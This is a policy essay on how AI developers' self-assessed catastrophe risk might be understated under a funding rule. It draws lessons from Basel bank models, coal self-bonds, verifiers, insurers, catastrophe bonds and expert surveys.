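When Germany introduced the Basel II rules in 2007, large banks could start using their own estimates of a borrower's chance of defaulting within a year to help set the capital they needed for a loan. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital for some loans and not for others. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared estimates for the same firm in the same year and found that they were 22–29% lower where they affected capital. Yet banks charged more interest on those loans, which suggests they knew about the risk. If actual default rates had replaced the reported estimates, the banks would have needed another €34.7bn of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

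The banks don't seem to have lowered their old risk estimates. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimate when an existing loan moved to the new rules. Supervisors could easily have spotted such a change. The underestimation was worse for loans made after the reform. The banks charged more interest on these loans, which counts against the innocent explanation that a bank tends to win business from the firms its model is too optimistic about, because it offers them the best terms. A bank that wrongly thought a borrower was safe should have charged less. An AI developer could similarly leave its published estimates alone and be slightly too optimistic about each new model.

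In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each estimates the same borrower's chance of default. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates that 15 large banks reported for such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default, and the gap between a weakly and a strongly capitalised bank could reach a full percentage point. The pattern also held within individual banks as their capital changed, so fixed differences in banks' attitudes to risk can't explain it. Some of these banks were still in a trial period, so their estimates did not yet determine how much capital they had to hold.

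The rules specified no penalty for a bank that estimated loan defaults badly. For trading losses, they raise a bank's capital requirement if its losses exceed its own estimate too often. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied these breaches at large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank with an accurate model would average 0.63 breaches a quarter, and the banks in the study averaged 0.54. But when a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter.

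Market volatility alone can't explain Begley and colleagues' result, because they allowed for shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter. Bankers nonetheless tend to blame volatile markets for breaches. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that they did so in 2025, when a run of breaches raised JP Morgan's capital requirement. Breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009, so an AI regulator shouldn't take much comfort from a few quiet years.

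Some of the differences between banks' figures are legitimate. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) examined more than 100 banks and attributed most of the variation in their average risk weights to differences in what they owned. Banks also ranked the same borrowers in much the same order, which suggests that their models captured real differences in risk. But they disagreed about how high the risk was, and a funding rule depends on the level as well as the ranking.

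More recent European figures reflect even better on the banks. The European Banking Authority, an EU regulator, found that banks' default estimates at the end of 2024 were on average above the ten-year default rate for every type of loan it compared (EBA (2026)). EU banks also estimate default risk for their accounts, and those estimates are usually lower than the ones that set capital. If banks were simply understating risk to hold less capital, the capital estimates would be lower, but the rules raise those estimates by requiring safety margins and minimums.

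Supervisors still judged about 10–13% of estimates in several portfolios to be unjustifiably low, and rarely more than 5% unjustifiably high. This was after a repair programme that began in 2016, which some banks had not finished by late 2025. Money and Banking's *Courting Crisis* (2026) explains that the Basel Committee had meanwhile agreed a minimum to stop banks using their models to cut capital too far. Supervisors can therefore correct much of the bias, but European supervisors had years of default records, and an AI regulator would lack such records for catastrophes.

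### Coal companies that promised to pay

In coal mining, the company's assessment of its own finances matters more than its assessment of risk. A 1977 US law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine, for example by regrading and replanting it. Before mining, they must provide enough financial assurance for the regulator to do the work if they don't. The law also lets states accept a "self-bond", the company's own promise to pay, with no collateral or third party behind it (GAO, *Coal Mine Reclamation*, 2018).

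Only companies that seemed financially sound could use self-bonds. According to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, a company needed a history of solvency and had to meet one of three tests, such as having at least an A credit rating or a net worth of at least $10m. Its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.

These conditions matter most when a company is in financial trouble, which is also when they are hardest to enforce. Suppose a company with a net worth of $1bn has promised $250m, the most it can under a limit of a quarter of its net worth. If a fall in coal prices cuts its net worth to $200m, its limit drops to $50m, and it must find $200m of outside security when lenders and surety companies trust it least. Insisting on that security could push the company into bankruptcy, but without it the regulator has only the failing company's promise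 to cover the $200m.

Three of the largest US coal companies filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. Taxpayers nearly had to pay for the clean-up, according to Wyoming Public Media (2018). The states had required financial assurance so that they wouldn't depend on how a bankruptcy turned out. Wyoming had been looking to reform the practice since 2013 but had no concrete proposal until 2017, after the bankruptcies.

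In August 2016 the federal mining regulator advised states to check whether companies with self-bonds still qualified for them, and to stop accepting new self-bonds. It could only advise, because the law leaves the choice to the states. The next month it said it planned to examine changes to its own bonding rules.

GAO then interviewed federal and state regulators, industry bodies and environmental groups, who said it was hard to judge a mining company's financial health, to decide whether it qualified for self-bonding, and to replace its self-bonds once it no longer qualified. Some thought self-bonds had become riskier since Congress first allowed them. GAO asked Congress to consider abolishing them. As of February 2026 Congress had not done so, and a 2024 bill to end the practice did not get past a House committee (GAO).

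Coal companies still used self-bonds at the time of GAO's review. IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, put them at $1.2bn, about 12% of all coal clean-up assurances, with $426m in Wyoming alone. The Western Organization of Resource Councils, which represents landowners, saw a good opportunity to get rid of them. It argued that surety bonds seemed fairly cheap, and that the companies still using self-bonds had good credit ratings and could afford to switch, according to Climate Home News' *US agency calls for ban on controversial coal mine 'self-bonds'*.

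Likewise, a regulator that might eventually want outside security from an AI developer should ask for it while investors and insurers are still willing to provide it. If a rule exempted developers with strong finances, the regulator could ask for security only after those finances had weakened.

The company behind a surety bond might itself fail. Surety companies backed about $8bn of coal clean-up, or 76% of the total, and regulators told GAO they had sometimes struggled to judge whether a surety company was financially stable. If many mining companies failed together, surety companies would face many claims at once. The same could happen with AI if one company guaranteed several developers whose models shared a weakness.

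A self-bond would be worth even less for AI than for coal. A coal company usually fails for reasons unrelated to its clean-up costs, such as weak demand, whereas an AI disaster could create the claims and ruin the developer at the same time. Under the 25% limit, the developer in the illustration, with $20bn of assets, could promise about $5bn. But its victims could already sue for the full $20bn, so the promise would neither add to their compensation nor give the developer more reason to take care.

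The comparison is less useful for predicting how developers would estimate their risk. Regulators know that a mine will need restoring and can inspect the land. With AI, they would have to judge both whether a disaster will happen and how much it would cost.

### When clean-up costs more than expected

Companies that extract other minerals, drill for oil and gas on land, or build wind and solar farms may also have to provide financial assurance for restoring the land. In a separate review of the federal rules, GAO found that only those for surface coal mining allowed self-bonds. The required amount generally depends on the estimated cost of restoration, subject to set minimums, according to a summary of GAO's review from WGEA, an international group of environmental auditors.

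Outside security solves the problem of a company promising to pay with no money behind the promise, but it covers only the costs included in the estimate. Regulators and others told GAO that getting more money from coal companies can be difficult when unexpected costs appear, such as long-term treatment of polluted water.

A cost discovered later can be as large as the original estimate. Suppose a company posts $50m to regrade and replant a mine, and the regulator later finds that water from the site will need treatment costing $2m a year indefinitely. If the fund earns 4% a year after inflation, it needs another $50m to pay for the treatment. By then the mine may have closed and have no income. A minimum amount helps when a company's estimate is suspiciously low, but it wouldn't help here unless the regulator had set it with polluted water in mind.

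The same thing could happen with an AI model. A developer might post a sum based on the risk of cyberattacks, then discover after release that the model also makes a biological attack easier. The required amount would rise just as the developer faced pressure to withdraw the model and lost the income from it. If the developer had released the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, withdrawing the model wouldn't remove the danger. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring some of the money before release to cover dangers not yet identified, though it would have little evidence for choosing the amount.

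### AI developers' assessments before money depends on them

No rule currently requires a frontier developer to hold or post more money when it assesses its own model as riskier. Existing assessments therefore provide only a baseline and can't show how developers would respond to such a rule. Developers already have some reason to prefer a low assessment, because under their own safety frameworks a dangerous result can mean adding safeguards or delaying a release.

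That starting point is weak. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 developers' frameworks and found a median of 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. They calculated that a developer would score 51% if it adopted the best practice found among the 12 on each criterion, but the room for improvement varies widely between the four parts of a framework.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every developer's best practices combined |
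|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

Risk analysis matters most for a funding rule because it includes deciding how much risk is acceptable and which measurements would show that a model exceeds it. It is also where developers have least to learn from one another. Copying competitors could greatly improve a developer's governance, but a developer that adopted the best ideas from all 12 would still score only 28% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods needed may not exist yet.

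Most developers also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A danger outside those categories could be left out of the assessment, as the polluted water was.

Some developers have weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without a clear justification. A weaker commitment can be reasonable if a developer has learned that a test was useless or a threshold was in the wrong place. But developers don't always publish a list of changes and the reasons for them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a weaker commitment was justified. Many frameworks also say that the developer "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so a developer that didn't pause could argue that it had kept its commitments.

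Few developers have described strong internal checks on these decisions. Only Anthropic documented a role similar to a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the 12 developers scored zero on involving internal auditors. The German banks still underestimated defaults, even though their regulator had to certify their extensive risk management systems before they could use their own risk models. Most AI developers would start with fewer documented safeguards against the same temptation to underestimate risk.

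These scores cover only published commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. They also based their criteria on a risk management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped write, so a developer might score badly because it takes a different approach. The scores don't show that any developer has deliberately understated a risk.

Similar bias in AI developers' risk assessments would be hard to show even if it had occurred. Researchers could detect the banks' bias because every bank was estimating the same thing, the chance that a particular borrower would default within a year. AI developers' frameworks rarely define risk in measurable terms, so there is no common figure to compare across developers or years.

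California's SB 53 already gives developers a mild financial reason to be vague. It allows fines of up to $1m for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine doesn't depend on how risky the developer thinks its model is, but a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious lawyer might advise against precision. A funding rule would give developers a stronger reason to be vague, since the $0.8bn yearly holding cost in the earlier illustration is 800 times the maximum fine for one violation.

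## Who else could assess the risk, and how could understatement be checked?

The developer in the running example saves $0.4bn a year in holding costs when it reports a 0.5% risk instead of 1%, whether or not the lower figure is true. A regulator can respond by relying less on the developer's figure or by getting a more trustworthy one.

### Floors that ignore the developer's estimate

Bank regulators set floors, which are minimum requirements that a bank's own risk assessment can't lower. Under the output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its own models and again with the regulators' standard formulas, and the total it uses must be at least 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard formulas give $500bn and the models give $300bn, the bank has to use $362.5bn. At a required ratio of 12%, it needs $43.5bn of capital instead of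 $36bn.

The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, is cruder than a risk-based rule but harder to game. Money and Banking argues that regulators need both because each makes up for the other's weakness.

Suppose a regulator's own schedule sets an AI developer's required amount at $10bn, and the developer's estimate can't lower it below a floor of 72.5% of that, or $7.25bn. A developer that falsely reported zero risk would then save $0.22bn a year, instead of $0.8bn without the floor. But the floor also shrinks the reward for actually reducing risk. If the developer buys the $0.3bn precaution and honestly reports a 0.5% risk, its required amount falls to $7.25bn, instead of the $5bn it would be without the floor. It saves $0.22bn in holding costs and $0.1bn in expected losses of its own assets, which is only slightly more than the precaution costs. With a floor above 75%, the precaution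 would cost more than it saved.

The US government set nuclear plants' indemnity fees by multiplying each plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, regardless of how careful the operator was. Trout points out that this can't have encouraged operators to be more careful, except perhaps by designing a less powerful plant.

An AI floor would need a basis that the developer can't argue down. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains several measures that could serve. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. It would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a floor tied to the threshold would miss newer models that reached the same capability with less compute. Trout would account for improvements in training methods by multiplying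 compute by an efficiency factor that a government agency estimates.

A floor based on AI development spending would rise when a developer spent more on safety, because the bill's definition of that spending includes security and evaluation. If the floor were 5% of spending, a developer would have to post another $5m for every $100m it spent on safety testing. A floor based on revenue avoids this problem, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A floor based on capability tiers constrains a developer only if someone else runs the tests that determine its tier.

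Regulators can also remove a floor later. In March 2026 three US banking agencies proposed new capital rules with no output floor. The proposal would end the requirement that the largest US banks calculate their capital using both their own models and the standard method, then meet the higher figure. For losses on traded securities, it would make the standard figure a cap, so a bank whose model gave a higher figure could use the standard one. The agencies had already cut the leverage requirement for the eight largest banks from 5% to an average of 3.9%, effective April 2026, and the proposals would reduce it to about 3.7% by the end of 2027. These details come from Money and Banking, which opposes the changes. The agencies accepted comments until 18 June.

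A cap encourages honesty in one way, because reporting a risk above it doesn't raise a bank's requirement any further. But nobody has to fund the extra risk. Another part of the American proposal would lower requirements where banks have too little price data to model a risk well, whereas the Basel rules raise them. An AI rule that copied this part would reward developers for not testing.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

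The FRONTIER Act would also require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them. It defines the largest developers as those with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years. The verifier could see unredacted records, inspect systems and question staff. It would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier finding, it would have seven days to file a correction. A funding rule could require the verifier to include a probability in its report, and the rule could then use that figure instead of the developer's.

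The main objection is that the developer chooses and pays the verifier. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this to the position of credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition among verifiers strengthens it.

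The developer could get a low figure even if every verifier were honest. If it could tell from five verifiers' published methods which one would give the lowest estimate, it could choose that verifier and gain as much as by choosing among five methods of its own.

Supporters reply that a lenient verifier would lose its licence. The bill would require revocation if models the verifier had approved failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Weil answers that officials would need enough expertise to second-guess the verifiers, and that officials with that expertise would have little reason to outsource the work.

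That answer goes too far, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government is more likely to lack capacity than competence. Under the plan, government examiners would permanently do a share of the verification themselves, so that they could reproduce the verifiers' results.

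These repeat checks matter more than the threat of losing a licence after a disaster. Suppose a verifier's licence is worth $500m, and it would lose a client worth $50m a year if it reported the true annual risk of 1% instead of 0.5%. If it could lose the licence only after a disaster, leniency would cost it an average of $5m a year. If officials repeated its work and had a 20% chance each year of catching the error, leniency would cost it an average of $100m a year. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order another assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings.

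The same bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A merely careless verifier would therefore risk little more than losing its licence. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners were checking the same risks, and reduce it as verifiers took over from the examiners.

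ARI would also make verifiers less dependent on the developers they assess. The government would do all the examinations at first. If enough qualified verifiers emerged, the developer would eventually choose one for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, verifiers would rotate, and no verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. A marked difference between the two assessments would prompt a review. For example, if the chosen verifier estimated a risk of 0.3% and the assigned one 1%, the required amount would be $3bn under the first estimate and $10bn under the second.

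Rotation and revenue caps are harder to apply in a small industry. Each rotation replaces people who have learned how a developer's systems work. A verifier with five equal clients gets 20% of its revenue from each, so a cap below 20% per client would force it to find work elsewhere.

Some outside checking has already begun without a funding requirement. In September 2026, California enacted two laws that set up systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic and OpenAI promised that month to give outside evaluators embedded access, and several developers signed a White House accord that commits them to independent auditors. The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in early November, and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session in January 2027.

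### Insurers that pay for their mistakes

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance and make the insurer the verifier. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risk would pay for the mistake in claims, and one that overestimated it would lose the customer. The insurer could employ the same specialists as a verifier, or hire a separate firm that would answer to the insurer instead of the developer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging AI models.

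Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical and other products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted accurate tests because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they want strict tests. However, many of the people an AI model could harm have never used it.

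Insurance also limits the harm from shopping around. A developer would still choose the lowest of five quotes, but an insurer that kept winning customers by underestimating their risk would lose money on them. Experienced insurers therefore tend to quote more than their own estimate suggests. But they learn this slowly when losses are rare, and an underwriter could spend a whole career collecting premiums for a once-in-a-century disaster without seeing a claim.

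Unlike a rule based on self-assessment, this arrangement gives a developer a reason to investigate its own risks. Insurers charge more when they can't tell how large a risk is, so a developer that tested too little would pay a higher premium. Weil expects policies to last a year and cover the developer as a whole. The insurer would reassess the risk sooner if there were a major change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights.

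Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect catastrophes too large for the insurer to pay for. Suppose two models each have a 1% yearly chance of causing $2bn of harm. The first also has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100bn of harm, and the second a 1% chance. Expected harm is $120m a year for the first and $1.02bn for the second, more than eight times as much. But an insurer with a $2bn policy limit expects to pay out $22m a year on the first and $40m on the second, so the second model's premium might not be even twice the first's.

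For these extreme risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some direct public oversight. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring of AI agents, mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. That is plausible for cyberattacks and for models that escape control, but less convincing for biological weapons, because safeguards that stop a model from helping to make them might prevent few ordinary insurance claims.

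### What bond prices could reveal

Investors in bonds that pay out after an AI disaster would also lose money if they underestimated the risk. If the bonds trade publicly, outsiders can follow their yield to see how dangerous investors think a developer is.

That yield is hard to turn into a probability because the result depends on how much investors want beyond their expected loss. If they want an extra four to six times that loss, as AI Frontiers assumes, a 12% coupon implies that they see a 1.7% to 2.4% yearly chance of losing their principal. If nervous investors wanted an extra ten times, the same coupon would imply only 1.1%. Yields are more reliable for comparing developers. If two developers' bonds have the same trigger and maturity, and one yields 12% and the other 18%, investors probably think the second developer is riskier.

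Investors would know what developers publish and journalists uncover, but wouldn't see unpublished tests. Most would lack the expertise to judge the technical evidence, so they would probably depend on auditors' ratings. If developers choose and pay those auditors, the bond price will mostly reflect any leniency in the ratings.

A developer could also manipulate a small bond market cheaply. Suppose a regulator estimates the risk by dividing the yield by six, and a developer has $100m of bonds to sell. The developer could secretly pay friendly buyers $1m a year to accept a yield one percentage point lower. That would reduce the regulator's estimate by about 0.17 percentage points and the required amount by $1.7bn, saving the developer about $130m a year. An unexpected change in yield is a good reason to inspect a developer, but yields shouldn't set the required amount.

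Companies can be more candid about risk when they sell shares, because they may face lawsuits if they fail to warn investors about an important one. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic filed documents for a planned share sale that warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. A general warning costs a company much less than reporting a high probability of harm would under a funding rule. Still, a regulator could compare what a developer tells investors with what it reports under the rule.

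### A survey that rewards candour

Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian Truth Serum, the scoring method in Trout's proposed survey of experts, in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The score for an answer is

*score = ln(actual share / average predicted share)*

The average here is the geometric mean. Suppose 100 experts each say whether a type of model has more than a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster.

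| Answer | Actual share | Share predicted by those who said yes | Share predicted by those who said no | Average prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 40% | 20% | 26.4% | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 60% | 80% | 71.3% | −0.17 |

"Yes" wins even though most experts said no, because more of them said yes than the group had predicted. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

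The method works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen signs of danger will expect more "yes" answers than other experts do, and so will think the group's average prediction for "yes" is too low. Answering "yes" is then the expert's best choice, if enough others answer honestly. In the best case, developers' staff could reveal what secret tests imply about the risk without revealing the tests.

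The serum is less useful for secrets that very few people know. If only three of the 100 respondents know about a danger, and the group predicts that 5% will say yes, an honest "yes" scores −0.51. This is a serious weakness, because the regulator most wants to know about dangers that only the developer has found.

Developers also have a financial incentive to understate the risk. If the required amount depended on the average of 100 numerical estimates, a developer that answered zero instead of 1% would lower the average by 0.01 percentage points and save $8m a year under the $10bn rule. The reward for candour would have to outweigh that saving.

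Under Trout's alternative, a developer's answer would not affect its own fee but would still count towards its competitors' fees. If developers agreed to give low answers, each would be tempted to break the agreement and push up its rivals' costs. But the same temptation could lead developers to exaggerate, so the rewards would still have to make honesty worthwhile. Trout's sample question is also about a model trained with a given amount of compute. Unless the survey distinguished between developers' safeguards, a careful developer would pay the same as a careless one.

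A group that coordinates its responses can make dishonest answers score higher than honest ones. Suppose 30 of the 100 respondents agree to answer "no" while predicting that 99% will say yes. If the other 70 answer and predict in the same proportions as before, "no" is now far more common than predicted and scores +1.29, while an honest "yes" scores −0.34. If the answer and prediction scores have equal weight, each member of the group loses about 2.7 points because of the false predictions. A developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake could compensate them for that.

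Trout would impose heavy fines for collusion, reward people who expose it, and make sure the vast majority of respondents were independent experts. The example suggests that an honest majority isn't enough. Developers also couldn't survey the experts beforehand, because respondents would then base their predictions on that survey instead of what they knew.

### Starting from the worst case

Under a rule based on self-assessment, a developer that doesn't test for a danger posts nothing for it. For environmental damage, Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings instead proposed in *A Flexible Assurance Bonding System for Improved Environmental Management* (1990) that a company post a bond equal to the best current estimate of the worst damage its project could do. The company would bear the cost of uncertainty, getting money back with interest as it showed that the damage hadn't happened or would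 be smaller than feared.

Assuming a high risk until tests show otherwise gives the developer a financial reason to test. In the earlier example, tests with a one-in-ten chance of raising the risk estimate from 1% to 3% added an average of $0.16bn a year to the developer's holding costs. If the regulator instead assumed 3% from the start and required $30bn, the same tests would have a nine-in-ten chance of lowering the requirement to $10bn. That would save the developer $1.6bn a year, so the tests would reduce its holding costs by an average of $1.44bn a year.

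A developer would want to submit only reassuring test results. If it could run ten tests and report the best three, its bond would shrink even though the regulator had learned little about the risk. The regulator would need to approve the tests in advance and require every result, including those from tests the developer abandoned.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), by Jason Shogren, Joseph Herriges and Ramu Govindasamy, identifies three main obstacles to such schemes: moral hazard, companies' limited access to cash, and legal restrictions on contracts. Bonds are easiest to use when the regulator can observe what a company does, the possible damage is small and well understood, and there is a clear date for returning the money.

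Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. The $30bn bond is already more than the $20bn that the developer in the illustration owns. The worst case for AI has no obvious limit, so a regulator would have to choose a smaller sum that developers could post. There is also no natural end date, because someone might find a dangerous use for a model years after its release, when the developer had already recovered most of the bond. The scheme would be more workable for a limited release, with part of the money returned at each stage after agreed tests and the rest held for as long as people could use the model.

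### Making false statements easier to prove

A regulator could also let the developer assess its own risk and punish it for lying. The FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for a knowingly false statement in a transparency report is $1m a day, or $365m over a year, which is less than the $0.4bn a developer saves by falsely halving its estimate.

The fine needed to deter lying depends on the chance of getting caught. If investigators have a 10% chance each year of exposing the lie, a fine above $4bn makes lying unprofitable. The developer has $20bn, so it could pay that fine, but not the $40bn fine that would be needed if it paid only after a disaster. Better detection can therefore solve much of the problem of uncollectable fines.

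Internal records make understatement more likely to be detected. If a developer must keep every risk estimate with its date, investigators can compare the figure managers used to approve a release with the one they reported. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. Regulators can already demand some documents. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for material on recent security incidents and safeguards.

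Employees can reveal what the records leave out. OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues describe. ARI would give whistleblowers legal protection. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause, but members of the public could report safety incidents confidentially. A reward would be a stronger incentive to report. For example, 10% of a $4bn fine would be $400m, probably enough to outweigh the loss of a career and company shares. Rewards might also attract weak or invented accusations, so the regulator should pay only after proving the case.

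These penalties deter only provable lies, not skipping tests or choosing a method that understates the risk. A regulator could address both by specifying the minimum tests and the method in advance, and treating a missing result as a violation.

Honest corrections need different treatment from deliberate understatement. For filings on the automation of AI research, ARI would protect developers that corrected their own mistakes in good faith, and would never penalise one for a truthful disclosure alone. A risk-scaled requirement comes close to imposing such a penalty, since a developer that truthfully raised its estimate from 1% to 3% would pay another $1.6bn a year. The regulator could give the developer a few months to fix a newly reported danger before raising the required amount, and restrict use of the model in the meantime.

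### Which remedies work together?

An assigned verifier and a large fine for lying work better together, because the verifier's access to records makes a lie more likely to be caught, so the fine can be smaller. A worst-case bond needs both, since it rewards a developer for showing the regulator only favorable evidence. If verifiers have broad immunity, they have less reason to look carefully, and the combination is much less effective.

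That immunity would also complicate Weil's suggestion that an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could make insurers the verifiers. The bill protects a licensed verifier against "all claims for loss" from a catastrophe involving a model it has assessed, apart from the narrow exception for wilful misconduct. An insurer might use this to resist paying victims, so the amendment would need to exclude from the immunity both insurance claims and the liability for false assessments that Weil wants. The bill also requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, which would probably rule out an insurer owned jointly by the developers.

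Insurers can normally refuse to pay if a customer has lied to them. That encourages honesty, but it would leave victims uncompensated when a developer had hidden the danger. The law could instead require the insurer to pay victims and let it recover the money from the developer. The developer would still have a reason to be honest, but a limited one, since it could lose no more than its assets.

A floor works with any source of estimates and limits the damage when the estimates are wrong. But a higher floor reduces what a developer gains from evidence that its model is safe, which weakens the worst-case bond in particular. A regulator that trusts its assigned verifiers can set a lower floor than one that relies on the developer's own figures.

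Publishing assessments helps investors and insurers but can undermine the survey. If verifiers publish their estimates just before taking part, everyone can predict their answers, and the scoring can no longer reward them for revealing something unexpected. The regulator would have to collect the survey answers before publishing the verifiers' reports.

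## How large a sum could frontier developers provide?

The richest frontier developers could post far more of their own money than insurers and bond investors would provide for them. Insurers would probably provide about $500m of the $10bn required in the power-law illustration with *a* = 1 and a 1% risk. Anthropic could have paid the full $10bn 13 times over from the cash it reported in October 2026. Neither source would cover much of the losses from a disaster on the scale of a pandemic.

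### What insurers and investors would put up

Trout expects insurers to charge 6–10% of the limit and offer little cover beyond $500m. On those terms, the largest catastrophe policy a frontier developer could buy would cost $30m to $50m a year. Ordinary cyber insurance with the same limit typically costs between $0.25m and $2.5m. Insurers would charge so much more for catastrophe cover because they have almost no past claims or court cases to help them set a price.

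Companies in older industries can buy much more insurance. Airlines and nuclear operators buy single policies worth billions, and some companies combine several. Trout puts the largest such combination at $20bn and treats that as the limit of commercial insurance. US property and casualty insurers together had a surplus (assets beyond what they owed) of about $1.1tn, but that money also has to back every home, car and factory they insure.

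OpenAI's insurance cover is smaller than Trout's $500m limit. The company had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks, according to an October 2025 Financial Times report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged the policy, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that build frontier models.

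During 2026 many insurers prepared to cover less AI risk. More than 60 US property and casualty insurers filed to exclude AI from their policies, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Some may never use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. The insurer CFC, by contrast, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June, but CSIS found that specialist AI policies cover at most $25m to $50m per customer.

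The main obstacle for insurers is that thousands of companies may rely on the same model, and more claims data would not change that. Kalinich worries that one mistake by an AI provider could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer that sold a developer $500m of cover might also insure hundreds of the developer's customers against the same fault, so it has to count all those policies towards the most it can afford to lose at once.

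AI Frontiers estimates that if five developers each paid $10m a year in catastrophe bond coupons, the combined $50m would support about $350m of collateral at a 14% coupon or $500m at 10%. That is $70m to $100m per developer. AI Frontiers suggests the market could grow to between $3bn and $5bn within years, helped by regulation and growing investor confidence.

At the same coupons, the larger market would cost developers between $300m and $700m a year, less than 1% of Anthropic and OpenAI's current combined revenue. The developers could therefore afford much bigger bonds than the first estimate implies. Finding enough investors would be harder, because they would have to risk losing their entire investment on an event whose probability nobody can estimate well.

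### What developers have of their own

In mid-2025, Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20bn bill. Anthropic had about $2bn of annualised revenue and a valuation of about $60bn. Trout thought that for the next few years Anthropic, like other AI start-ups, would probably be judgment-proof at $20bn, meaning unable to pay such a bill in full, although it was the most likely of them to be able to raise more money.

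Anthropic's financial position is now very different. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141bn and still has $131bn of it. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8bn, more than in the first half of the year. It reported a first-half net loss of $80.7bn, but Mowshowitz attributes this to a rise in the value of its shares, which increased the recorded cost of notes that convert into shares. Its cash flow over the same period was positive, at $3.9bn.

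These figures weaken part of the case for a loss-absorbing requirement. The developer in the illustration would have taken the precaution if it stood to lose more than $60bn, and Anthropic has more than twice that in cash. Anthropic therefore isn't judgment-proof today, at least for a $100bn disaster.

Anthropic may not keep its cash for long. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800bn, about six times its cash. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives a smaller figure in its headline, a "$441 billion asterisk", and warns about the company's growing commitments. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts can be cancelled early. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) describes an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month until May 2029, which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice.

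Suppliers could also compete with victims for whatever was left. Suppose Anthropic failed after a $100bn disaster with its $131bn intact, and its suppliers claimed $200bn for broken contracts. If all claims ranked equally, victims would receive about $44bn. A $10bn escrow account for victims would raise that to only about $48bn, because they would still share the other $121bn with suppliers. A $100bn account would pay them in full.

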